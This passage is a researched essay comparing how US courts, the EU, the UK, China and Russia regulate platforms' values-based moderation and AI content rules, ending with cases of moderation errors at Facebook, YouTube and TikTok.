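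The First Amendment also protects platforms' moderation choices. In 2021 Texas passed a law that barred the largest platforms from removing, demoting or demonetising posts because of their viewpoint. Florida passed its own law limiting moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to lower courts, which had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also explained why Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. It reasoned that a platform using its own standards to decide what appears there is making expressive choices, much like a newspaper editor choosing articles.

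Texas said it wanted to prevent "viewpoint discrimination". The majority replied that the phrase describes what governments may not do. A state may not interfere with private speakers, even those who control very influential outlets, to achieve its own idea of ideological balance. It may still promote a variety of views in other ways, such as by enforcing competition law.

The Texas law would require platforms to be neutral between viewpoints. The state's lawyer told the Court that a platform could remove all posts about Al-Qaeda but could not remove only the favourable ones. By the same logic, a platform that wanted to downrank praise of extreme fasting would also have to downrank doctors' warnings about it.

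Under *Moody*, an American platform may downrank all five example posts, including the no-children essay, and no state may order it to stop merely because the state wants a better balance of opinion. The majority recognized this legal right without saying that platforms use it well, or that users have no moral complaint when a dominant platform downranks their opinions.

### What *Moody* left open

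In a footnote, the majority did not rule on feeds that "respond solely to how users act online", without independent standards about content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether a platform's owners still make an expressive choice if they simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let it decide what is hateful.

Her question applies even more to values moderation. If a company writes twenty pages on which attitudes to family life it disfavours, it has plainly made a choice, and the AI moderator carries it out. But if its entire instruction is "downrank bad values", it has left most of the choice to the model, and possibly to the firm that trained it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on how much a company can delegate before its protection weakens.

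A federal court in California has considered the footnote. A 2024 state law, SB 976, forbids platforms to give minors feeds based on their personal data or past behaviour unless a parent consents. It also lets parents limit the time their children spend on such feeds, with a default of one hour a day. In September 2025 an appeals court refused to block the rule on feeds, according to *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the state. Meta, TikTok and Google then brought their own challenges.

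On 5 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against them in its *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Judge Edward Davila separates two stages in the making of a feed. First, a platform applies its standards to exclude, label or demote content it disapproves of. Davila considers this expressive because it carries a "moral valence", since a company that removes hate speech conveys that hate speech is bad. Software then ranks the remaining content by predicting what each user will like, watch or comment on. Davila calls the result a "mirror" of the user's own interests. A person who watches cat videos gets more of them, whether or not the company approves of cat videos.

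The companies argued that the two stages cannot be separated and that their engineers make judgments throughout. Davila answered that choosing to maximise engagement is not a message, however many people work on it. He also pointed out that a ranking system may promote content that the company's own standards condemn, such as material that encourages self-harm.

If courts uphold this reasoning, values moderation by a company has more constitutional protection than an engagement-driven feed. A platform expresses itself when it downranks the fasting video because it disapproves of fasting, but not when it recommends the video to a girl because she finished three similar ones, so a state may regulate the recommendation. California could therefore reduce the repeated exposure that worries researchers without deciding which attitudes are unhealthy. Its law does not mention fasting, and minors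 can still search for the videos.

Critics reject the distinction between predicting what users want and making a value judgment. Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, argues that predicting what people want is a judgment, and that publishers and shops have always reflected their customers' interests. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow to platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Masnick has a point about bookshops, since an owner who stocks whatever sells is still choosing books. The line is also hard to draw when one system does both jobs. If YouTube sets its ranking software to favour "enriching" videos, it is using predictions to apply a value judgment.

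The ruling is preliminary, and Davila notes that further facts could change the result. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that later in August he also refused to suspend enforcement during the companies' appeal. In September they asked the appeals court to suspend enforcement, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

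### Punishing people for moderation work

American officials have also acted against people who moderate content or study moderation. In 2025 the State Department began denying visas to foreigners it accused of taking part in "censorship". It instructed consular officers by cable to look for past work in content moderation, fact-checking, compliance or "trust and safety", the industry's name for work that protects users. An organisation of technology researchers sued over the policy.

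In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg found that the policy burdened speech the First Amendment protects. *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (Masnick, 2026), written by a strong critic of the policy, quotes the opinion at length. The government's original memo had described foreign officials who coerce American platforms with threats of arrest, fines or payment freezes. Boasberg distinguished such coercion from the ordinary work of researchers, fact-checkers and platform employees, which the cable covered. One member of the organisation had stopped travelling abroad and would help with its advocacy only behind the scenes.

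As Masnick quotes it, the opinion leaves the question of whether platforms ought to moderate values to public debate, and bars the government from penalising people for favouring either more moderation or less. A 2025 presidential order against "woke AI" raises the separate question of what values the government may demand in the models it buys.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU regulates how platforms moderate without giving them a list of values to enforce. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires every platform to explain in plain language what it restricts and what tools it uses, including algorithms. Platforms must enforce their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Article 17 normally requires platforms to give users reasons for restricting their posts, and it expressly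 treats demotion as a restriction.

A platform in the EU may therefore adopt a values rule of its own, but it may not secretly downrank content for "disapproved attitudes to family life". Article 14 clearly governs how a platform applies its rules, but lawyers disagree about whether it also limits which rules a platform may write.

Article 34, by contrast, requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" they create. These include illegal content but also negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the services to take reasonable and proportionate measures against these risks, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

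Lawful content can contribute to several of these risks, and the Act's preamble directs platforms to consider it. A company that fears a fine might downrank lawful posts about dieting or immigration to show the Commission that it has acted. Vague terms such as "civic discourse" make this more likely, because no company can be sure it has done enough. The fasting video fits easily under the risks to minors and well-being. The pregnancy clip would fit only on a loose reading, and the no-children essay doesn't fit unless somebody treats an unpopular opinion as damage to civic discourse.

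But the Act also requires platforms to assess the risk of harm to freedom of expression, and Article 35 requires them to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights. They can also respond to risks by changing how a feed works. The Commission's best-known actions have focused on design and transparency. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Act.

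These cases suggest that the Commission is not using Article 34 to police opinions. They don't show how platforms behave when nobody is investigating them, and a company can do more than the law requires without being ordered to. The duties probably push platforms to moderate some lawful speech, most strongly where children's health is concerned.

### Britain's retreat from "legal but harmful"

Britain nearly adopted a more explicit duty. The Online Safety Bill of 2022 would have made the largest platforms assess the risks to adults from categories of lawful content that ministers would choose and Parliament approve. Each platform would then have had to state how it treated each category and apply that policy consistently. The bill did not require removal, so a platform's stated policy could have been to leave the content up.

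Opponents thought that platforms would remove the speech anyway. Once the government had labelled a kind of speech harmful, companies would face bad publicity and scrutiny from the regulator if they left it up, but little risk if they deleted too much. Opponents also objected that a later minister could add categories. Supporters replied that the duties only made companies be open about decisions they were already making in private.

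In November 2022 the government dropped these duties, saying it wanted to remove any incentive for companies to delete too much lawful speech. The Online Safety Act 2023 instead requires the largest services to follow their own published terms when they remove content. They must also offer adults optional filters for material such as encouragement of self-injury or eating disorders, and abuse based on characteristics such as race or religion. An adult in recovery could use such a filter to block the fasting video.

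The Act kept much stronger duties to protect children, which took effect in July 2025. Services that allow pornography, or content that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, must use highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing it. The eating-disorder category includes content that promotes "behaviours associated with an eating disorder", so it could easily cover a video that praises extreme fasting. Services must also protect children from a second category of content, including bullying, hateful abuse and dangerous stunts.

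A further category covers any other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. This is the closest the law comes to values moderation, but it requires a risk of harm, not just disapproval as in DeepHarm-7K's values category. The pregnancy clip would qualify only if someone produced evidence that such clips hurt children.

Ofcom has identified two kinds of content in this category, content that stigmatises body types and content that promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. The second kind shows how a rule about harm can end up restricting opinions. An AI moderator that had only Ofcom's description to apply might stop a 17-year-old preparing for a school debate from reading an essay that says people should not have children because the future is too bleak.

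## What happens when a government prescribes the values?

China's rules go further than Ofcom's, because they specify which values platforms should promote as well as which harms they should prevent. They refer to the core socialist values, a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. Four are goals for the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four describe a good society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law), and four describe a good citizen (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship).

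Few people would object to these twelve words, but they are hard to apply. Democracy and freedom are on the list, yet Chinese officials treat a call for competitive national elections as an attack on the political system. A moderator who had only the list would have to guess what the Party means by each word. Regulators and industry bodies have therefore spent years writing more specific rules.

### From twelve words to a hundred banned topics

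China's Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem took effect on 1 March 2020 and divide content into three groups. The first is content that the state encourages people to produce and share, according to *Provisions on the Governance of Network Information Content Ecology* by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. It includes material promoting the core socialist values. The second is illegal content, which the law firm Harris Sliwoski says includes material that might harm the nation's honour, undermine its policy on religion or spread superstition, along with pornography and incitement to crime. The third is undesirable but not illegal, and includes exaggerated headlines, celebrity gossip and sexual innuendo.

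Platforms must keep illegal content off their services. They must also resist undesirable content and keep it out of home pages, trending lists and recommendations. The provisions encourage them to put approved content there instead.

Video reviewers needed more detail than this. The China Netcasting Services Association had supplied it in January 2019 by publishing a list of 100 types of content that short-video platforms must remove. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2019), political subjects such as Taiwan independence and criticism of Party leaders came first, but the list also covered "money worship" and unhealthy views of marriage and love. The association issued a new version in December 2021. Gizmodo reports that it bans depictions of unconventional marriage and videos that promote cryptocurrency. It also bans the promotion of "sang culture", a resigned, self-mocking pessimism popular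 with young Chinese people.

The association presents itself as an industry body, but its charter commits it to upholding the core socialist values (China Media Project, 2021). The state can therefore obtain detailed rules about values without passing a law. The rules are more specific than a ban on "unhealthy values", though a reviewer still has to decide which views of marriage are unhealthy. The pregnancy clip would be an obvious candidate. DeepHarm-7K, which draws on Chinese standards of this kind, places the clip in its values category.

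Later rules extended the duty from content to recommendation algorithms. Since March 2022, companies that use these algorithms have had to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting content. The same rules gave users the right to turn off personalised recommendations, more than four years before Instagram began offering American teenagers that option.

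In August 2023 the Chinese government applied the core socialist values to text, images and video that AI services generate for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials have since proposed similar duties for AI companions. The draft described in Heise's *China*, open for comment until January 2026, would require companies to train AI companions on data that fits socialist values and embodies "excellent traditional Chinese culture".

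### How a chatbot passes the test

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), better known as national standard GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what upholding the values means in practice for developers. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China wrote it to support the filing process, which gives a company that wants approval a good reason to comply. Staff at Georgetown University, who published an English translation, doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

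Appendix A lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias based on ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, unauthorised use of someone's likeness, endangering health |
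| Failing in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in, for example, medicine or finance |

None of the eight risks in the first group matches one of the twelve values. For example, no entry covers dishonesty between friends or a lack of dedication to work. Some entries, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred, are explicit harms that many democracies also restrict. Others protect the state against subversion, separatism, and harm to national security, interests or image. The group also includes "false and harmful information" and anything else that Chinese law prohibits.

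In this standard, then, "core socialist values" mainly refers to political limits and ordinary illegal content. A chatbot could write the no-children essay without clearly violating any of the eight entries, unless an assessor decided it harmed the national interest. The short-video list intrudes much further into private life.

The tests begin with the training data. Before collecting material from a source, such as a website, a developer must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, meaning any of the 29 risks in the first four groups, the developer must reject the whole source. Suppose an assessor decides that 6% of the sampled articles from a foreign newspaper harm China's image. The developer must then exclude the entire newspaper, including its football reports and recipes.

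Developers must also filter the data they do collect. Under Appendix B, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and 96% of those must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98% of that must be clean.

Next, testers question the model from a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they update monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. People check the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and software checks its answers to a sample of at least 1,000. In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.

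A model can therefore give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. If the bank contains 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern separatism, a random draw of 1,000 will include about 25 of the 50. The model could get all of these wrong and still pass if it did well elsewhere. An average across all risks doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the subjects the government cares about most.

Officials don't rely on the developers' tests alone. Davies's *Communist AI?* summarises a 2024 Financial Times report that the regulator itself was questioning models about politics and President Xi Jinping. One company failed the first round without knowing why, and passed after "guessing and adjusting". The standard came later and may have reduced the guesswork, but the company's experience suggests that officials had left much of what they required unstated.

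### Why silence isn't enough

A model can most easily avoid wrong answers about Chinese politics by refusing to answer, so the standard limits refusals. Developers must build two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one for questions the model should refuse and one for questions it should answer. In a sample of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.

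The questions a model should answer must include ones on China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". If a student asks how China chooses its leaders, a model may lose marks for refusing to answer, or for harming the national image by calling the process undemocratic. The safest course is to repeat the official account. The limit on refusals also makes chatbots more useful, for example to students of Chinese history, and Western developers try to reduce needless refusals too. But combined with the political entries in Appendix A, the limit rewards a model for giving approved answers instead of refusing.

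Companies also have to watch what users type. The standard recommends a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated every week. If someone repeatedly enters illegal or unhealthy material, the company must take measures such as suspending the service.

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused about 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot about 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The answers the Chinese models did give were generally shorter and less accurate. One answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, as a Japanese scientist.

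It is hard to tell whether a mistake like that is deliberate. A developer might have trained the model to mislead, or filtered out so much material about Liu that the model made something up. The result is equally bad for the student who relies on it.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models. The US government competes with China over AI, but the center's finding is consistent with Pan and Xu's. Both studies tested models that came out before the standard took effect, so they can't show what it has changed. The studies also concern political facts, so they reveal little about whether Chinese models steer people towards approved views of marriage or work.

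### What officials remove

The official figures come from Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration, in *Better Serving the Nation and Benefiting the People through Governance of the Online Ecosystem* (2026). From 2021 to 2025, he writes, more than 60 "Qinglang" ("clear and bright") campaigns removed 828 million items of illegal and undesirable information, or about 450,000 a day, and took action against 170 million accounts.

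The 828 million cannot all be counted as cases of values moderation, because Zhuang gives no breakdown and the problems he mentions include online abuse, harm to children and malicious claims about businesses. A more recent campaign, against the misuse of AI, had removed 5.61 million items by September 2026. According to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), the campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that infringed children's rights. Platforms elsewhere also restrict most of these.

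A two-month campaign that the Cyberspace Administration began in September 2025 is a clearer example of values moderation. It was aimed at content that "maliciously incites negative emotions". Some of this was explicit harm, such as incitement to online abuse, and some was closer to fraud, such as accounts that stirred up anxiety about jobs or dating to sell courses. But the regulator also targeted excessive pessimism, including claims that hard work is useless or studying is pointless.

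A graduate who posts "I sent 300 applications and got nowhere, so why bother?" threatens nobody and may be describing her life accurately. The regulator aimed the campaign at malicious and excessive cases, which might spare her. But a platform that wants to avoid trouble has little reason to check whether she is malicious or just tired.

### From distorted views to wealthy bosses

The government's campaigns against micro-dramas are the most detailed example, because officials have published removals by type. Micro-dramas are scripted shows for phones, with dozens of episodes that each last a few minutes. In June 2026 the National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, began a two-month campaign against eight kinds of content. Alice Li lists them in *‘Distorted views’* (2026): material harmful to children, sexually suggestive scenes, displays of wealth, "distorted"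 views on marriage and relationships, superstition, violent revenge, sensational titles and copyright violations.

On 1 December the regulator announced a larger campaign and reported what it had removed so far that year. The figures below come from Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Short Drama Rules, Removing Thousands of Videos* (2026).

| Official reason | Removed in 2026 | Is it values moderation? |
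|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" or "vulgar" dramas | 195,000 | Partly, but officials don't separate disapproved attitudes from violence or sexual content |
| Other "harmful and vulgar material" | Nearly 1 million | Partly, for the same reason |
| "Formulaic" works | 280,000 | Mostly a judgement about quality |
| Stolen faces and voices | 42,000 | No |
| "Inappropriate" comments | More than 44 million | Unknown |

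If the categories don't overlap, formulaic works were the largest group of dramas removed, well ahead of harmful and vulgar ones. The number removed for their values alone could range from a few thousand to most of the 195,000.

The regulator had a practical reason to act against repetitive dramas. Companies released 490,000 of them in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025, and AI generated more than 90%. Any platform would need to reduce that volume. YouTube, for example, withholds advertising income from mass-produced, repetitive videos.

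But the new measures also restrict particular kinds of stories. Platforms must substantially reduce the share of dramas about domineering wealthy bosses, rebirth, sweet romance, revenge-driven comebacks and time travel, according to Lu and Jiang (2026), in *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing*. Recommendation and search systems may not favour such dramas, and Sixth Tone reports that platforms may not use these terms on their home pages.

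An AI moderator can recognise a wealthy boss more easily than it can decide whether a drama promotes worship of money. That may be partly why regulators single out these plots, though they also object to the repetition. But a drama's plot is a poor guide to its attitude, since a drama about a wealthy boss could show that he is a fraud and that his employees are better off without him.

Guo Xiaowei, a Beijing lawyer quoted by Lu and Jiang in the Party-owned newspaper Global Times, said that a drama can include a rich character without encouraging materialism. He wants removal decisions to identify the episode, scene and rule involved.

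Several other measures have nothing to do with values, so a government could adopt them without a list of approved attitudes. By the end of 2026, platforms must stop paying people to watch dramas, and they must remind viewers more often to take breaks. Oscar Zhou, a media scholar at the University of Kent, called this an unprecedented intervention in how the industry attracts users (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *China Declares War on AI Slop, Deletes a Year's Worth of Microdramas*).

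### Official reasons and public support

Chinese leaders are open about their political motive. In a November 2025 speech, Xi Jinping told the Party's leaders that if they could not meet the challenge of the internet, the Party "cannot hope to govern over the long term" (translated by Jia and Liu in *Xi Jinping on China's internet governance*, 2026). The Party journal Qiushi links online content to the security of the regime in *Continuing to Foster a Clean and Upright Online Ecosystem* (2026). Its editors blame online agitation for unrest in the Middle East and North Africa and for riots in Western countries, and argue that hostile forces use the internet to spread their ideology in China.

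They also give reasons that most parents would recognise, such as swindlers tricking old people into buying worthless health products and children becoming absorbed in vulgar videos. In Zhou's account, officials also fear that a huge number of similar stories, watched over a long period, will have a "cumulative indoctrination effect". This is the argument that small harms add up, and officials need the same evidence for it as anyone else.

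Qiushi reports that more than 95% of people are satisfied with the campaigns to clean up the internet, but it doesn't name the survey or give the question. Another figure, that over 90% of residents rate information security as neutral or better, includes people with no strong view among the satisfied. Many Chinese people probably support action against fraud, leaked personal data and online abuse, but that is little evidence that they want officials to discourage pessimism or stories about rich men.

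People may also hide their views in surveys. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick (2024) used list experiments, in which each person reports only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Support for the Communist Party was above 90% when researchers asked directly, but between 50% and 70% with this method. This gap is a good reason to distrust a 95% satisfaction rate, although the study wasn't about content moderation.

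On the social network Weibo, Lu and Jiang found both support for the micro-drama campaign and concern about it. A popular comment there called the dramas "highly addictive". After Xi called for clear standards of good and bad content, the business news outlet Yicai published an editorial, *Clarify What Makes Content Good or Bad, Protect the Health of the Online Ecosystem* (2026). Yicai accepts the core socialist values as the basic standard but asks for definitions with clear boundaries and for respect for people's different tastes, both refined and popular. Its request for clearer definitions suggests that the twelve values are not yet clear enough to enforce.

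Foreign critics are blunter. Harris Sliwoski summarizes the 2020 list of illegal content as "anything the CCP might not like". *China's Provinces at Forefront of Online Censorship Enforcement* (Azeem, 2020), a report for the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America, describes provincial authorities, state media, internet providers and platforms working together to suppress "rumors" early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

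In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after he had died of the disease. The police acted before the 2020 provisions took effect and were enforcing a rule about rumours, not values, but the case is a strong example of Mill's point that censors are fallible.

### Russia's traditional values and America's "woke AI"

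Russia's government has also tried to prescribe values, with quite different powers. In November 2022 Vladimir Putin signed a decree listing the country's "traditional spiritual and moral values", including patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The decree sets policy, and other laws impose penalties. Russia banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" aimed at children in 2013 and extended the ban to all ages in December 2022. A year later, its Supreme Court declared the "international LGBT movement" extremist, so people accused of organising or joining it can face prison.

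In November 2024 Putin signed a similar ban on promoting a refusal to have children. Fines can reach 400,000 roubles for an individual and 5 million for an organisation. Publishing the no-children essay in Russia would therefore be risky, although its author threatens no one. Since 2023 Roskomnadzor, the internet regulator, has also used software called Oculus to enforce such rules by searching images and videos for banned material, including "LGBT propaganda".

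The American example is much narrower. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

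The order itself isn't neutral. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology and cites ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as examples. A developer might reasonably conclude that officials will look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They must obtain documents about a model from its seller and give users a way to report answers that break the order's principles.

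| | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Online posts, recommendation systems and public AI services | Public promotion of specified ideas, online or elsewhere | Language models that federal agencies buy |
| Main penalties | Removal, closed accounts, suspended services and fines, with prison for some political speech | Fines, with prison for involvement in groups ruled extremist | A lost contract and, in some cases, the cost of withdrawing the model |
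| Role of the courts | Courts can't strike down a law as unconstitutional, and they answer to the Party | The Constitutional Court upheld the 2013 ban, and Russia left the European human-rights system in 2022 | Companies can sue the government, and independent judges can block its actions |

An American company can refuse the government's terms and sell the same model to everyone else, and no user risks a fine for posting what the model writes. Still, a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to adjust its model for all customers rather than maintain two versions. If it does, the government's preferences will reach ordinary users, who had no part in the contract.

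### Feasible to enforce, difficult to contain

China has shown that a determined government can make a whole industry adopt rules about values. According to Zhuang, more than 1,300 generative AI services have completed their filings, and together they have over five billion registered accounts. The rules add costs and make the models worse on politics, but they have not stopped companies from launching services that people want to use.

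Chinese authorities publish how much content they remove, but not how much of it was acceptable or how much forbidden material remains, so their figures don't show how accurately the rules work. A platform can report a large total by deleting too much. The best available clue to accuracy is DeepHarm-VL, which identified only 42% of the values videos in its own test, though a platform's private system may do better or worse.

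The broadcasting regulator itself doesn't seem willing to rely on software. Under the December measures, a person must review every micro-drama that an individual uploads before the public can see it. This is practical because about 1,800 micro-dramas appeared each day in 2026, including those from companies. It would be far harder for ordinary short videos, since Kuaishou's AI moderator alone handles about 600,000 a day.

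China's 2019 list already had 100 entries and covered money worship and views of love. The values applied first to posts, then also to recommendations, and later to the data that developers use to train AI. Meanwhile, the campaigns moved on to gloomy moods and popular plots. Each extension had some ordinary justification, such as fraud, addiction or a flood of AI-generated dramas. But few attitudes are clearly outside the powers of a regulator that may act against "unhealthy relationships" and "outdated ideas".

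We can't tell from China alone whether the values rules caused this spread. The Party controlled newspapers, films and broadcasting for decades before it had AI moderators, and no independent court or opposition party could stop it from extending that control to the internet. A values rule might have stayed narrow in a country with those checks. China's example therefore doesn't show that a platform in California that downranks the fasting video will go on to ban stories about time travel. The platform can't imprison its critics, journalists can investigate it, and some of its users can leave.

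Chinese platforms have an incentive to remove too much, even if every official is sincere. A platform that leaves up something officials dislike risks having its service suspended, while removing an innocent drama mostly harms its maker. The same incentive could arise elsewhere. Opponents of Britain's "legal but harmful" duties feared a weaker form of it, and an advertiser boycott could create it without any law. Guo's proposal would help in all these cases, because a moderator that has to name the scene and the rule it breaks can't remove a drama just to be safe.

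## What has platform moderation achieved, and what has it got wrong?

Unlike the Chinese authorities, American companies now publish a little about their moderation mistakes, and leaks and outside audits have exposed others. Most of the known mistakes were made in policing explicit harm. But in a few cases platforms hid content because of the identity or appearance of the people posting it, and these cases are the best available guide to how values moderation might go wrong in a democracy.

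### Copies, spam and scams

Automation works best on files that people have already judged. PhotoDNA, a hashing system that Microsoft introduced in 2009, can recognise a known child-abuse image even after someone has resized or slightly edited it. Technology companies have also shared hashes of terrorist images and videos since 2017. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). More than 2 million of those reports concerned photos and videos that users had shared or re-shared.

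These categories suit automated moderation because context rarely changes whether a post should be removed. Hardly anyone has a good reason to post a known child-abuse image, so a match is nearly enough to justify removal. Software can detect spam from behaviour, such as posting one link a thousand times in an hour, without understanding the content. Scams take more understanding, but they tend to leave traces such as a false web address. Meta says it removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

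The 92% covers only the advertisements that Meta removed, so it doesn't show how many scams Meta missed. A figure that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the US Senate in 2018 has the same limitation. He said that, of the Islamic State and Al-Qaeda content Facebook took down, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. A company that removed 100 terrorist videos and left up 900 could truthfully report 99% if AI had flagged 99 of the 100 first.

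Context does matter for new images. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken to show a doctor his toddler's infection. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Terrorist videos can also be evidence of war crimes. Human Rights Watch warned in a 2020 report that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes platforms have deleted. York and McSherry (2026) cite the report in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a two-part account for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group.

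### Arabic, African American English and the origin of Covid-19

Facebook had far more trouble when software had to work out why somebody mentioned a terrorist group. According to York and McSherry, internal documents leaked in 2021 by Frances Haugen, a former employee, showed that the company's terrorism classifiers wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the classifiers' deletions of Arabic content were mistakes, since Facebook is very unlikely to have deleted three-quarters of all nonviolent Arabic posts.

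A post that names an armed group may be reporting on it, mourning its victims or condemning it, and the name may also have other uses. In May 2021 Instagram removed posts about the al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem because a militant group on Meta's banned list has "al-Aqsa" in its name. Poor training data adds to the problem. York and McSherry cite a 2025 report that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels on examples in Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects of north-west Africa, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak them. Enforcement also differed between languages. A review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found in 2022 that the company had enforced its rules too strictly in Arabic, while it had no classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew.

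Hate-speech detectors have made a similar mistake with African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that classifiers trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to call tweets in this dialect offensive as other tweets. The classifiers had learned this from the labels people gave the tweets. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were less likely to label it offensive. The study shows how a moderator can learn its annotators' misunderstandings, though it tested research classifiers and so didn't measure how many posts platforms wrongly removed.

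Facebook treated the origin of Covid-19 as settled when it was still an open question. In February 2021 it added the claim that the virus was man-made to the list of falsehoods it removed. It lifted the ban in May, as scientists and the US government took the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously. The claim may well be false. Most American intelligence agencies judged that nobody had engineered the virus, and a laboratory accident would not prove otherwise, because a natural virus could also have escaped. But better detection would not have prevented Facebook's mistake, since an AI moderator that recognised every post making the claim would only have enforced the ban more thoroughly.

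### How YouTube hid LGBT videos

Restricted Mode is an optional YouTube setting that hides videos with potentially mature content. YouTube introduced it in 2010, mainly for schools, libraries and families. Software makes most of the decisions, using signals such as a video's title and description. It is meant to hide categories such as sex, violence, drugs and bad language, and no rule required it to hide videos about gay or transgender people.

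In March 2017 the British video-maker Rowan Ellis complained that YouTube's Restricted Mode was hiding LGBT videos. Other creators turned the setting on and found that many of their own videos had disappeared, including some with no sexual content. One of the hidden videos, by Tyler Oakley, was about Black LGBT people who had inspired him.

YouTube first replied that LGBT videos were available in Restricted Mode, but that those on "more sensitive issues" might not be. It apologised within days. In April it said it had fixed an engineering fault, making 12 million more videos available, including hundreds of thousands with LGBT content. It also opened a form for reporting mistakes and changed its guidelines so that videos in which people describe their experiences of discrimination could stay available in Restricted Mode.

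Only about 1.5% of YouTube's daily views came from people with the setting on, so most viewers would never have noticed it. But a gay teenager using a school or library computer was much more likely to have it on, and had more to lose from it.

YouTube never explained the fault in detail. The most likely cause is that words such as "gay" and "lesbian" often appear on sexual videos, and the software had learned to treat them as signs of mature content. If so, a rule about explicit material became a judgement about identity without anyone deciding that it should. A values classifier would have many more chances to learn such associations, because attitudes to family and sex are part of what it classifies.

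Conservatives also objected to Restricted Mode. PragerU, which makes videos promoting conservative views, sued YouTube in 2017 for hiding some of them, and a group of LGBT creators sued in 2019. Courts rejected both groups' First Amendment claims because YouTube is not part of the government. EFF (2025) noted reports that some of Meta's moderation "mistakes" had heavily censored LGBT content too.

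### TikTok's rules on looks and poverty

In December 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked TikTok guidelines that told moderators to limit the reach of people they thought likely to attract bullies. The guidelines gave disabled people and people with facial disfigurements as examples, and a list of accounts to restrict also included fat and gay users. TikTok showed some of their videos only in the country where the user posted them, and dropped others from the main recommendation feed once they passed a certain number of views.

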